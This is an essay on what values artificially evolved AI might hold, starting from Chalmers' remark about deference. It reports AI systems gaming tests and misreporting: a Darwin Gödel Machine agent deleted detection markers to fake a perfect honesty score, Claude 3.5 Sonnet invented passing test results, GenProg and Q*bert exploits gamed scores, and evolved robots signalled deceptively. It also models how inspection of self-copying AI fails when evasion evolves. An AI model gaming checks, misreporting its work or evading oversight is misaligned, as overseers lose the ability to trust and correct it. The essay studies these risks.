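# What values artificial evolution would give to superintelligent AI

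## Chalmers' remark about evolved AI

Artificial evolution builds a system without anyone designing each of its parts. An engineer starts with a population of candidate programs, varies them, keeps some, and repeats the cycle many times. Biological evolution produced human intelligence through a similar but undirected cycle, so philosophers and AI researchers have wondered whether artificial evolution could produce machine intelligence, and what values such a machine would have.

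In his long article *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers wrote only one sentence about what evolved AI would want, doubting that it would defer to humans. Later writers reached bolder conclusions. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter discussed competition among AIs in a 2012 symposium on the article, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection favors selfish AIs. Their arguments need premises that Chalmers did not supply.

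### The intelligence explosion

Most of the first half of Chalmers' article concerns the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to intelligence far beyond the human level in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work would therefore also be better than any human at designing machines. It could build a machine better than itself, and that machine could do the same.

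Chalmers uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than any human, and AI++, or superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He argues that, "absent defeaters", there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades after that, and AI++ within decades more. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to make other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest.

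The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible because, as he notes, better sex does not lead to more intelligent babies.

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on a proportionality thesis, under which increases in intelligence bring proportional increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers admits that the thesis could fail. If a 10% gain in intelligence brought only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would keep rising forever but never go more than about 21% above its starting point. He thinks diminishing returns of this kind are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he doubts that they would occur, because among humans small differences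 in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who was not enormously cleverer than the average person yet designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance.

### Evolution as a route to AI

Chalmers names four ways in which people might first build AI. Brain emulation would simulate a human brain neuron by neuron. Direct programming would mean writing the program from scratch, perhaps with a large database of knowledge about the world. Machine learning would give a simple system a learning algorithm and expose it to the right environment. Artificial evolution would vary a population of AIs and select among them. He doubts that direct programming will succeed, but he rules out none of the four.

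Brain emulation is poorly suited to an intelligence explosion, because past a certain point, copying a brain more faithfully doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Programs, learning algorithms and evolutionary algorithms can all be improved, so artificial evolution is an extendible method. Chalmers also thought that if AI is possible at all, a learning or evolutionary process should be able to produce it. In his article, evolved AI is therefore a real possibility and a good candidate to begin the series of systems that ends in superintelligence.

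Chalmers also uses evolution as evidence that AI is possible. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so humans, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

### What natural selection requires

The remark about values borrows the idea of natural selection from biology. Its standard definition comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970). *The Units of Selection* reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions: individuals in a population differ in their bodies or behavior, those differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction, and fitness is heritable, so offspring tend to resemble their parents in how well they reproduce. Lewontin says the population will evolve while these conditions hold.

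Head lice are a familiar example of unintended selection. Permethrin, the common ingredient of lice treatments, belongs to a family of insecticides called pyrethroids, and some lice carry heritable mutations that protect them from it. Parents use the treatment to get rid of lice, but the protected lice survive and lay eggs while the others die, so the treatment breeds resistant lice without anyone intending it. Shops have sold permethrin over the counter since the 1980s, and *First evidence of the mutations associated with pyrethroid resistance in head lice*, a study of lice from Honduras, attributes a strong selective pressure on lice across the world to those decades of heavy use. *Evaluation of resistance of human head lice to pyrethroid insecticides*, a pooled analysis, found more than half of head lice resistant. Resistance has already made treatment less effective, according to *Frequency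 of pyrethroid resistance in human head louse treatment* by Mohammadi, Azizi and colleagues (2021).

A simple model shows how fast this can go. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, sets it out in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. Let *p* be the share of a population that carries variant A, and let *W*A and *W*B be the average numbers of offspring that carriers of A and B leave. The share of A in the next generation is then

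*p*′ = *pW*A / (*pW*A + (1 − *p*)*W*B).

If one louse in a hundred is resistant and resistant lice leave twice as many offspring as others, the resistant share is just under 2% after one generation and about 56% after seven. These figures only illustrate how the advantage compounds, because they are calculated as if each louse reproduced alone and copied itself exactly.

Two features of Lewontin's definition matter for machines. He does not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so offspring can resemble their parents through genes, culture or anything else. He also does not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster. He even applies the conditions to molecules. In experiments that he reports, strands of RNA copied themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme, and occasional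 copying errors produced variants. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, the original strand took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present. Because Lewontin's conditions are so general, Hendrycks was later able to apply them to AI systems.

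In 1985 Lewontin called the three conditions necessary and sufficient for evolution by natural selection, but Godfrey-Smith gives a counterexample to their sufficiency. In a population where large individuals leave more offspring than small ones, but some offspring of large parents are small, the two effects can cancel exactly. The population then stays the same even though all three conditions hold. A precise prediction requires knowing how faithful the copying is as well as who leaves the most copies. The term "natural selection" also has broad and narrow uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* places Lewontin's definition with the broad use, which covers the whole cycle, while the narrow use picks out a single contributor to it.

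### The passage itself

Chalmers discusses evolved systems in the sixth section of his article, where he asks how people could give AI systems good values. He uses "values" very broadly, for a system's goals, desires and preferences, and concedes that it may be anthropomorphic to assume that AI systems have any. Someone who programs an AI directly can try to write its values in. For instance, if the system works by decision theory, it has a utility function, which ranks outcomes numerically, and whoever sets that function in effect sets the system's values. Designers who use learning or evolution do not control the system's final state and can influence it only through the starting point, the algorithm and the course of the process.

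He then calls questions about value "particularly worrying" in the evolutionary case. Systems that have evolved by "maximizing the chances of their own reproduction", he writes, are "not especially likely to defer to other species such as ourselves". But he adds that designers keep some control over the values of evolved systems "by selecting for certain sorts of action", just as they can reward certain sorts of action in a system that learns. Both methods produce systems disposed to act in the ways the designers chose.

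Chalmers says nothing more on the subject, and his claim is modest. "Not especially likely" leaves the probability vague and falls well short of predicting hostility. An AI could also lack deference toward humans and still wish them well, as a good neighbor does. Chalmers neither claims nor implies that evolved AIs would value survival and reproduction above benevolence, so support for that stronger conclusion has to come from later authors.

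He also gives no argument for the modest claim. The phrase "other species" suggests an analogy with animals, where a lineage usually gains nothing from giving way to a different lineage. The analogy is plausible when systems' own reproduction determines which of them persist, but much weaker when a designer decides, since a designer can copy the systems that defer. Chalmers treats both cases as evolution in the same paragraph, without asking how far his worry about the first applies to the second.

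### Why a failure to defer would matter

Even the modest claim matters in the article, because Chalmers thinks an AI can be dangerous without having bad intentions. If a powerful AI+ is merely neutral about something people value, he says, people cannot expect the world to conform to that value in the long run. He expects that humans would not survive a system that valued scientific progress and was indifferent to human existence. If a system valued humans only as one kind of conscious life among others, it would be unclear whether they would survive. An evolved AI that took no account of human wishes would be a similar case.

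The economist Robin Hanson argues instead that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values. Chalmers replies that a system much more powerful than humans, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey human laws. This reply is persuasive if one or a few systems become far more powerful than everyone else, which an intelligence explosion would tend to bring about. It is less persuasive if there are many AIs that need one another's cooperation.

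Even if the first system had good values, later ones might not. Chalmers expects a system to pass its values to the successors it builds, but he sees several ways this could fail. In a crisis, saving the world might require a powerful successor at once, with no time to get its values right. Mistakes in construction can also change values that every system was trying to preserve. These risks exist however the first system is made, including by direct programming, and evolving it adds doubt about whether its values were good to begin with.

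Developers may not try to prevent any of this. Precautions can slow work down or limit its results, and Chalmers expects financial, intellectual and military competition to push people toward ignoring them. When he raised the matter with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would probably not try to stop AI+, because stopping would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first. The competition he describes here is among human developers. He does not connect competition among the AIs themselves with evolved values.

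If people have the choice, Chalmers would prefer AI based on humans, through brain emulation or enhancement. An emulated person would probably keep the original's basic values, including their faults, which people at least understand. Failing that, he recommends giving AI systems human-friendly values, going slowly, and studying early systems in virtual worlds before letting them act outside. He does not think confinement would hold a superintelligence, but it would give people a chance to see how early evolved systems behave before relying on them.

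### Whether intelligence could correct the values

The argument so far assumes that intelligence and values are independent, so a system could become far more intelligent and keep its original goals. Chalmers connects this view with David Hume, who thought a being could value anything, however rational it was. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant is right and rationality increases with intelligence, an intelligence explosion should bring a morality explosion, and superintelligent systems would presumably be benign.

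The difference matters a lot for evolved AI. On the Humean view, whatever goals evolution left in a system can persist through to AI++. On the Kantian view, a sufficiently intelligent descendant might find those goals irrational and drop them. It might equally drop goals that human designers had instilled, so designers would have less control on this view, even though it gives them more hope.

Chalmers leans toward Hume without being certain. He lists several ways the Kantian hope could fail. A system might be intelligent without being rational, or Kant's "rationality" might already include morality and so have no special tie to intelligence. Intelligence could also shape values in a direction other than the moral one. He has a reservation about the Humean side too, because discussions of AI tend to assume a mind whose goals are separate from its reasoning. He finds it far from obvious that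 all AIs will have such a mind, or that humans do. An evolved system seems especially unlikely to have this division, since nobody laid out its parts in advance.

### The 2012 reply

Two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries from the symposium on his article. In the part on negotiating the singularity, he discusses an "AI nanny" that would hold back more advanced systems, legal contracts between humans and machines, and ways to confine AI. He says he has little to add to Hutter's analysis. He does not return to the values of evolved systems.

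Chalmers does return to evolution as evidence that AI is possible, but he now gives it "a secondary role" behind the argument from brain emulation. One commentator, Arkady Plotnitsky, had suggested that evolution might need more complexity than people can reproduce in the time available. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a subtler worry. Intelligence may evolve extremely rarely, but those who wonder about it will find themselves on a planet where it did, so its appearance on Earth is weak evidence of how hard it is to produce. Chalmers still thinks the evolutionary argument is worth taking seriously, and he agrees that the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses offers some support that this worry does not undercut.

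The demotion concerns whether evolution shows that people can build AI, and leaves open what an AI built through artificial evolution would value. Chalmers did not withdraw artificial evolution as a possible path to AI, and he wrote that it already had some strong accomplishments within its first few decades.

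## Selection by score and selection by reproduction

The word "evolution" in Chalmers' remark covers two processes. In selection by score, the computer copies programs according to how they score on a test the designers wrote. In selection by reproduction, programs copy themselves, and all that counts is how many copies each one leaves. Engineers have mostly used selection by score, but Chalmers' worry is based on selection by reproduction.

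### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm runs the cycle of variation and selection inside a computer. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, gives the example of a legged robot that has to walk without falling.

The engineer begins with a population of, say, a hundred control programs, each a list of numbers that determines how the robot moves its joints. The first hundred can be random, and most will make the robot fall over at once. The engineer scores every controller with a fitness function, a rule that turns behavior into a number, such as how far the robot gets before it falls. The computer deletes the eighty controllers with the lowest scores and makes five copies of each of the remaining twenty. As it copies, it changes a few numbers at random, and it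 may also combine parts of two parents. The new hundred go through the same test. Most of the random changes make a controller worse, but a few make it slightly better, and because better controllers leave more copies, the improvements add up over many generations.

Lehman and colleagues compare this to horse breeding, where a breeder mates the fastest horses, or the smallest. The controllers do nothing to copy themselves. They contain no instructions for making another controller, and the computer would copy the ones that fell over if the fitness function rewarded falling.

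The term "fitness function" can mislead readers who know "fitness" from biology, where a fit organism is one that can expect to leave many offspring. In an evolutionary algorithm, the engineer writes a function that scores each controller, and the score determines how many offspring it leaves. Rewriting the function therefore changes which controllers will leave descendants.

### When programs copy themselves

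Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike processes in computers and other artificial systems, often use no fitness function. Their digital organisms are short programs that include instructions for copying themselves. The organisms compete for processing time and for memory to hold their copies. Copying sometimes introduces errors, so offspring vary. A program that copies itself in fewer steps leaves more descendants, and after enough generations most of the population resembles it. Lehman and colleagues note that such experiments typically serve to study evolution and have no direct engineering purpose.

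Chalmers' phrase "maximizing the chances of their own reproduction" describes these organisms well but the robot controllers only loosely. The controllers also evolved by reproducing, in that the hundredth generation descends from whichever controllers the computer copied most, and they meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and unequal reproduction. But Chalmers' conclusion also requires that deference leave a system with fewer descendants. Among programs that copy themselves it usually would, because processing time spent on someone else's wishes can't be used for copying. A designer who does the copying can reward deference instead, as breeders did with obedience in dogs. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, likewise holds that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

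Real cases can combine both kinds of selection. Programs might copy themselves while people inspect the population and delete the ones they dislike. The outcome would depend partly on whether people delete those programs faster than the programs copy themselves.

### How strict the inspectors have to be

Imagine a population of AI systems that copy themselves, and suppose one variant is biologically selfish, meaning that it gains descendants at the others' expense. Perhaps it takes processing time that the other systems were using. It makes up 1% of the population and leaves 10% more copies than the rest. The easiest way to follow it is through its odds, the number of selfish systems for each unselfish one, which begin at 1 to 99. Each generation multiplies the odds by 1.1, so after *t* generations

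odds = (1/99) × 1.1^*t*.

The variant makes up half the population after about 48 generations and 99% after about 96. If the systems copied themselves once a day, reaching 99% would take a little over three months.

If the designers inspect every generation and remove a share *d* of the selfish systems, leaving the others alone, the variant's odds are multiplied by 1.1(1 − *d*) each generation. The variant spreads only if that factor is above 1, which requires *d* to be below about 9%. Inspectors who catch 5% slow its spread but don't stop it. The factor is still 1.045, and the variant grows from 1% of the population to half in about 104 generations. If they catch 20%, the factor drops to 0.88, and the variant shrinks from 1% to about 0.3% in ten generations.

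For a variant with any advantage *s*, the inspectors win when (1 + *s*)(1 − *d*) is less than 1, or equivalently when

*d* > *s*/(1 + *s*).

If a selfish variant leaves 1% more copies than its rivals, designers need to catch about 1% of the selfish systems in each generation to hold it in check. With a 10% advantage, they can still miss ten out of every eleven. They need to catch half of a variant that leaves twice as many copies as its rivals, and 90% of one that leaves ten times as many.

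Some of the model's simplifications make inspection look more effective than it would be. The model leaves out the mistaken removal of harmless systems. If inspectors wrongly remove a share *f* of the harmless ones, the threshold rises to (*s* + *f*)/(1 + *s*), so with *f* at 5% they need to catch nearly 14% of the selfish systems instead of 9%. The model also leaves out mutation. If one harmless system in a thousand produced a selfish offspring in each generation, inspectors who caught 20% of the selfish systems would never eliminate the variant, and its share would settle at a little under 1%.

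The most doubtful assumption is that *d* is fixed, because the ability to avoid detection can also evolve. Suppose the inspectors catch 15% of the selfish systems, so the variant is dying out. If they catch a mutant only half as often, its *d* is 7.5%, its odds grow by a factor of about 1.02 in each generation, and it spreads.

A new selfish variant starts as a single copy and can easily die out by chance, which the model ignores because it treats the population as infinitely large. Biologists often use a Poisson distribution for the number of copies a variant leaves. If the average is 1.1, the variant's line dies out about 82% of the time. This helps the designers if selfish variants are rare accidents, but does little if they arise every day.

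The arithmetic also assumes that selfishness can come and go without affecting anything else, which was not true in an experiment that Lehman and colleagues report. Researchers let digital organisms secrete a substance that helped their neighbors, then made producing it a greater disadvantage. Most populations quickly lost the trait, but some kept it every time the researchers repeated the experiment from the same starting point. In those populations, the genes for secretion overlapped with genes needed for metabolism, so a mutation could hardly remove one without damaging the other. Cooperation in an AI system might survive in the same way if it were bound up with the system's competence. Nobody planned the overlap, though, and a designer who wanted one would have to find out how to produce it.

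### Tierra and its parasites

In 1990 Thomas Ray built Tierra, an early demonstration of selection by reproduction in software. He ran self-copying programs in a virtual machine, a computer simulated inside another computer. He deliberately made copying unreliable so that the programs would mutate. To make room, the system deleted the oldest programs and those that generated the most errors. Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

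Tierra's most famous programs were parasites. An ordinary program carried the code for copying its own genome. Programs found pieces of code by searching for a matching pattern, which Ray called a template, and the match could be in their own code or a neighbor's. The parasites had lost their copying code and ran a neighbor's instead. They were shorter, so they took less computation to copy and left more descendants.

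Other programs then evolved templates that the parasites could not match, and parasites evolved that got around this immunity. Hyper-parasites took parasites' processing time and used it to copy themselves. Social programs appeared that ran partly on their own code and partly on that of identical neighbors, which benefited both. Cheaters later evolved that took processing time from the social programs.

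Tierra's parasites are the right kind of evidence for Chalmers' worry, because nobody designed them or set a test for them to pass. Traits spread if they helped a program get copied, and these traits often harmed neighboring programs. But cooperation evolved in Tierra too, so selection by reproduction does not produce only biologically selfish traits. The programs were also very simple and had nothing resembling a goal, which makes them a poor guide to what a superintelligent system would want. Even Tierra depended on Ray, who designed an instruction set that could tolerate errors, decided that old programs would die, and could have switched the machine off at any time.

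### The organisms that stopped replicating under test

The computer scientist Charles Ofria came close to running the inspection experiment by accident. He was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster, which would have obscured his measurements. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent.

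Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then started to rise. Ofria eventually realized that he had given the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to stop replicating whenever those inputs appeared, so they passed.

He changed the test's inputs to match those of the normal environment, which helped but did not solve the problem. Organisms in this system ran faster if they performed certain tasks, and they evolved to perform them only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test and surviving, and afterwards it still replicated faster than its ancestors.

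Ofria's filter was weak because he tested each mutant only once, when the mutation arose, while the model's threshold *s*/(1 + *s*) applies to inspection in every generation. A single test that catches half of the fast mutants halves the number of fast lineages that get started, but it does not slow the lineages that get through. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. This worked, presumably because organisms could no longer look slow to the experimenter without being slow.

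This did not require the organisms to understand that they were being tested. The filter deleted mutants that replicated quickly during the test, and some of the remaining mutants replicated quickly everywhere else, so the result is not evidence that the organisms intended to deceive.

### Loopholes in the score

Selection by score avoids the problem of uncontrolled copying, but programs evolve toward whatever the designers measure, which is often not quite what they meant. Lehman and colleagues think this is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users. One of their examples is GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned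 an empty list, which the tests counted as in order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and all its competitors got perfect scores.

The researchers closed these loopholes by changing the tests. They could do so because the failures were easy to see once someone looked, and because a broken sorting program does no harm while people look for the bug. These conditions qualify Chalmers' point that designers keep some control over evolved systems by selecting certain sorts of action. Selecting for deference requires a score that distinguishes deferential systems from those that only look deferential.

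Selection by score can also produce the selfishness that designers hoped to avoid. Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved small wheeled robots that scored points for finding food and avoiding poison, and that could signal to one another with a blue light. Under conditions that favored altruism, robots evolved to light up when they reached the food. In other cases, robots came to treat blue as a sign of food, and competing robots then evolved to shine blue at the poison. Some robots lit up at the food but drove behind it, where the others could not see their light. Deception evolved even though the researchers chose which robots reproduced, because the conditions they had set made the robots rivals.

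The two kinds of selection can operate at once. In early experiments with genetic programming, which evolves the code of computer programs, the programs kept growing until they greatly slowed the process. Most of the added code did nothing. Researchers found that it protected the programs from mutation, because a random change was less likely to hit code that worked. The added code didn't raise a program's score, but it spread because programs that carried it were more likely to have offspring that worked as well as they did. Even an engineer who controls every copy can end up with traits that are there only because they survive copying.

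### Evolution with language models

The examples so far come from small programs and simple robots. Researchers also run the same loop with large language models, which power chatbots and can write and edit code.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name, the successor to FunSearch (2023). A person supplies a starting program and an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs. It puts one of them, the parent, into a prompt with a few others as inspiration, and asks a language model to improve the parent. It then scores the edited program with the evaluation function and adds promising results to the database, where they can become parents. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve adds only correct programs that rank near the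 top.

The method works very well on problems that a computer can grade. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting on Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Novikov and colleagues also applied it to more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. At Google it improved data center scheduling and sped up the training of the language models that AlphaEvolve itself uses. The faster training is a small instance of the feedback that Chalmers expected from an intelligence explosion, although people still chose the goal.

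*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a 2025 account of AlphaEvolve's work on mathematics, describes its loop as one that "mimics natural selection".

The comparison is fair in that programs are varied and copied. But the programs in the database do not copy themselves, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically supplies the fitness function. The variation also differs from nature's, because a language model proposes changes after seeing earlier programs and their scores, so there is some reason to expect the changes to help.

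Writing a good evaluation function is hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions, even though a computer could check the answers to their problems. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a system defers to human wishes.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) comes closer to reproduction, because its programs write their own successors. It starts with a single coding agent, a language model wrapped in ordinary code that lets it read, edit and run files. In each round the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent examines its performance record, proposes a new feature and builds it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the offspring on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.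 After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks taken from SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, up from 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The improvement seems to be real, because the agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which played no part in its evolution.

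The agents write their successors, but the system decides which agents reproduce. It chooses parents in rough proportion to their scores and, among agents with similar scores, prefers those with fewer working offspring. An agent that has already left many descendants is therefore less likely to reproduce again, the reverse of what happens in Tierra. Only the requirement that offspring can still edit code resembles natural selection, since an agent that cannot edit code could not reproduce.

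Zhang and colleagues also tested whether evolution could remove a fault already present in the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out the results of software tests it had never run, including a report that all of them had passed. The researchers had the agents' code insert special markers whenever the model actually used a tool. Their detector searched the model's own text for those markers, which would show that the model had imitated a tool's output.

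One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 honestly, for example by deleting invented tool results from the output. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing even though the agent still invented tool results. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents because they cheated this way more often when they could see it. Since the system favors high-scoring agents as parents, it would have tended to select the one that cheated.

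In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had language models evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs called warriors share the memory of a virtual machine and try to crash one another until only one is running. In each round, new warriors evolved against all the earlier winners. Separate runs produced warriors that behaved in similar ways and did well against opponents in general. This is selection by score, because people set the rules and the computer did the copying, but the score rewarded surviving by destroying rivals. Human control over copying does not make the results friendly if the humans reward aggression.

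*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution by a measure defined over clades, each made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not change how the system chose parents or kept its archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points to later systems, including Hyperagents, in which the agents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The designers still control how parents are chosen. If agents could change that too, an agent that raised its own chances of being copied would spread whether or not it did its job well, and selection by score would become selection by reproduction.

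### How gradient descent differs

Evolution did not train the language models inside these systems. Developers train them mainly by gradient descent, which adjusts a single model little by little. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training the computer measures the model's error, known as the loss, for example by how improbable the model rated the word that actually came next in a text. It then calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

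new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss.

Suppose a model has one weight *w* and a loss of (*w* − 3)², which is smallest when *w* is 3. The slope at any point is 2(*w* − 3). Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves the weight to 0.6, then 1.08, and reaches about 2.7 after ten steps. An evolutionary algorithm would try various numbers around 0, keep those with the lowest loss, and try more numbers around them. Either method works with one weight, but with billions, a random change will rarely help much, whereas the slope gives a useful direction for every weight at once.

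Gradient descent needs no population, makes no copies, and has no variants competing to leave more of them. Lewontin's conditions therefore do not hold, and training does not favor models that are good at reproducing. It has no equivalent of Tierra's parasites. In that respect, Chalmers' premise does not describe the main method developers now use to build AI.

In another respect, gradient descent is close to selection by score. Developers choose the loss, or the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions, and training strengthens whatever improves that number. Training can therefore find loopholes just as evolution does, and Lehman and colleagues connect their stories about fitness functions to what AI safety researchers call reward hacking. Evolution strategies, a family of evolutionary algorithms, are mathematically close to gradient descent. They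 make many slightly altered versions of a model, score them all, and move the model toward the average of the alterations, weighted by their scores. If the alterations are small and numerous, this moves the model in roughly the same direction as gradient descent would. A team at the University of Freiburg used this method on the Atari game Q\*bert, and the model learned to exploit a previously unknown bug that raised its score to nearly a million points, compared with an earlier best of around 24,000.

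The choice of method also affects where an evolved agent's dispositions come from. Zhang and colleagues kept the language model fixed, so evolution could change the tools and instructions around the model but not its weights. Any tendency the resulting agents had to follow or ignore human instructions therefore came largely from how Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained before the experiments.

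## Being selected for reproduction and valuing reproduction

Tierra's parasites spread because they left more copies than their hosts did, but they were short lists of instructions and did not want copies. Chalmers' remark is about systems that do want things, and it bases a claim about what they value on how they came to exist. This inference assumes that individuals descended from a long line of good reproducers will care about reproducing. Humans descend from such a line, and most of them do not care about reproducing in the way this assumption requires.

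### Two senses of selfishness

Some of the premise's appeal comes from the word "selfish". In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins described genes as though they schemed to get themselves copied. This was shorthand for the fact that genes become common when they help to build bodies that are good at passing them on. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that Dawkins kept the metaphor separate from selfishness in the ordinary sense, and that selfish genes can sometimes build altruistic individuals. A gene that leads a bird to wear herself out feeding her chicks is selfish in Dawkins' sense, because some of the chicks carry copies of it, but nobody would call the bird selfish.

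Boudry and Friederich give the example of cocker spaniel genes, which could be said to manipulate breeders into copying them by producing floppy ears and soft fur. They consider this description misleading rather than false, because the breeders' taste in dogs already explains the ears. Genes for obedience are selfish in the same sense. An argument that goes from selfish replicators to a selfish AI therefore uses "selfish" in two senses, and its conclusion doesn't follow.

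The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson made a similar distinction about altruism in *Unto Others* (1998). Behavior is altruistic in the evolutionary sense if it lowers the fitness of the animal that performs it and raises the fitness of others. It is altruistic in the psychological sense if it comes from a desire for another's good for its own sake. A honeybee that stings a bear to defend the hive usually dies, so stinging is evolutionary altruism regardless of what, if anything, the bee wants. A father who loves his children for their own sake is a psychological altruist, even though caring for them raises his fitness.

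Sober and Wilson also argued that selection for reproduction probably produced some of this unselfish love. A parent who helps a crying child only because the noise is unpleasant could get the same relief by walking away. Walking away wouldn't satisfy a parent who wants the child to be well, so that parent's children should survive more often. This makes it plausible that evolution produced unselfish concern but doesn't prove it, since a lasting sense of guilt, for instance, might keep a selfish parent caring for the child just as reliably.

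Boudry and Friederich count an AI as selfish in the ordinary sense only if its continued existence, and perhaps its reproduction, is among its unconditional goals, regardless of what its designers want. A chess program does not qualify, because its "goal" of winning ends with the game and it has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world. Biologically selfish traits can therefore spread among programs too simple to be selfish in the ordinary sense, as they did in Tierra.

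### Adaptations and fitness

Even an animal that has goals need not have reproduction as one of them. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides called organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a feature that spread because it helped an organism's ancestors to reproduce. Natural selection spreads mechanisms that worked in the past, and individuals run those mechanisms in whatever circumstances they meet, whether or not doing so serves their fitness there.

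Taste shows the difference between being selected for reproduction and valuing it. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* observes that if taste buds pursued fitness, people on a diet with too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting, which doesn't happen. In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes taste as an adaptation to a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit that people still have in a world of cheap chocolate.

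Contraception is the most direct human counterexample to the idea that being selected for reproduction means valuing it. Sexual desire reliably led to children until people found ways to have sex without pregnancy. Many kept the desire but chose to have few children or none. If people valued reproduction itself, they would behave very differently. For example, men would compete to donate to sperm banks. Adoptive parents also devote years to children who carry none of their genes, and blood donors help strangers who can't return the favor.

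This counterexample is limited because reliable contraception is recent and selection has not stopped. If some people have a heritable desire for children as such, and contraception lets them leave more descendants than people who merely desire sex, that desire will spread. With a 10% advantage and perfect inheritance, the takeover would need roughly 2,400 years in humans, compared with about three months in software that copies itself daily. Human values differ from fitness partly because the human world changed faster than human genes could follow. In an AI population selected by reproduction, that gap might close much sooner.

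### Why indifference may be enough

Humans value many things that helped their ancestors reproduce, even though they may not value reproduction itself. Selection explains why hunger, fear of death and love of one's own children are all strong. Boudry and Friederich, who criticize the evolutionary argument about AI, accept that an instinct to preserve oneself and gather resources raises inclusive fitness in virtually all circumstances. (Inclusive fitness also counts the offspring that an animal helps its relatives to raise.) The exceptions they mention are social insects that die defending a hive and parents who risk their lives for their young, and in both cases the beneficiaries are kin.

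AIs that evolved by copying themselves might likewise end up protecting themselves, accumulating processing time and favoring their own copies, without ever thinking that reproduction is good. Humans would not be among their kin. Chalmers claimed only that such systems are unlikely to defer to other species, and they could fail to defer simply by giving human wishes little weight. People's treatment of wild mammals is a discouraging precedent. Humans and their livestock now make up more than 96% of mammalian biomass, according to figures that Boudry and Friederich cite. People caused this mostly because they wanted the land, and they didn't need to hate the wild species to do it.

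Two things weaken this reply. First, inherited feelings can reach well beyond the cases that shaped them. Care for strangers may have grown out of care for kin and neighbors, with help from reciprocity and reputation, and many people extend it to animals. Second, an inherited drive may cause little trouble if it is easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, compares unintended AI preferences to hunger. Ancestral selection made hunger powerful, but it is now easy to satisfy. The paper argues that the danger comes from leaving AIs in a position where the best way to satisfy such a preference is to get around their developers' control.

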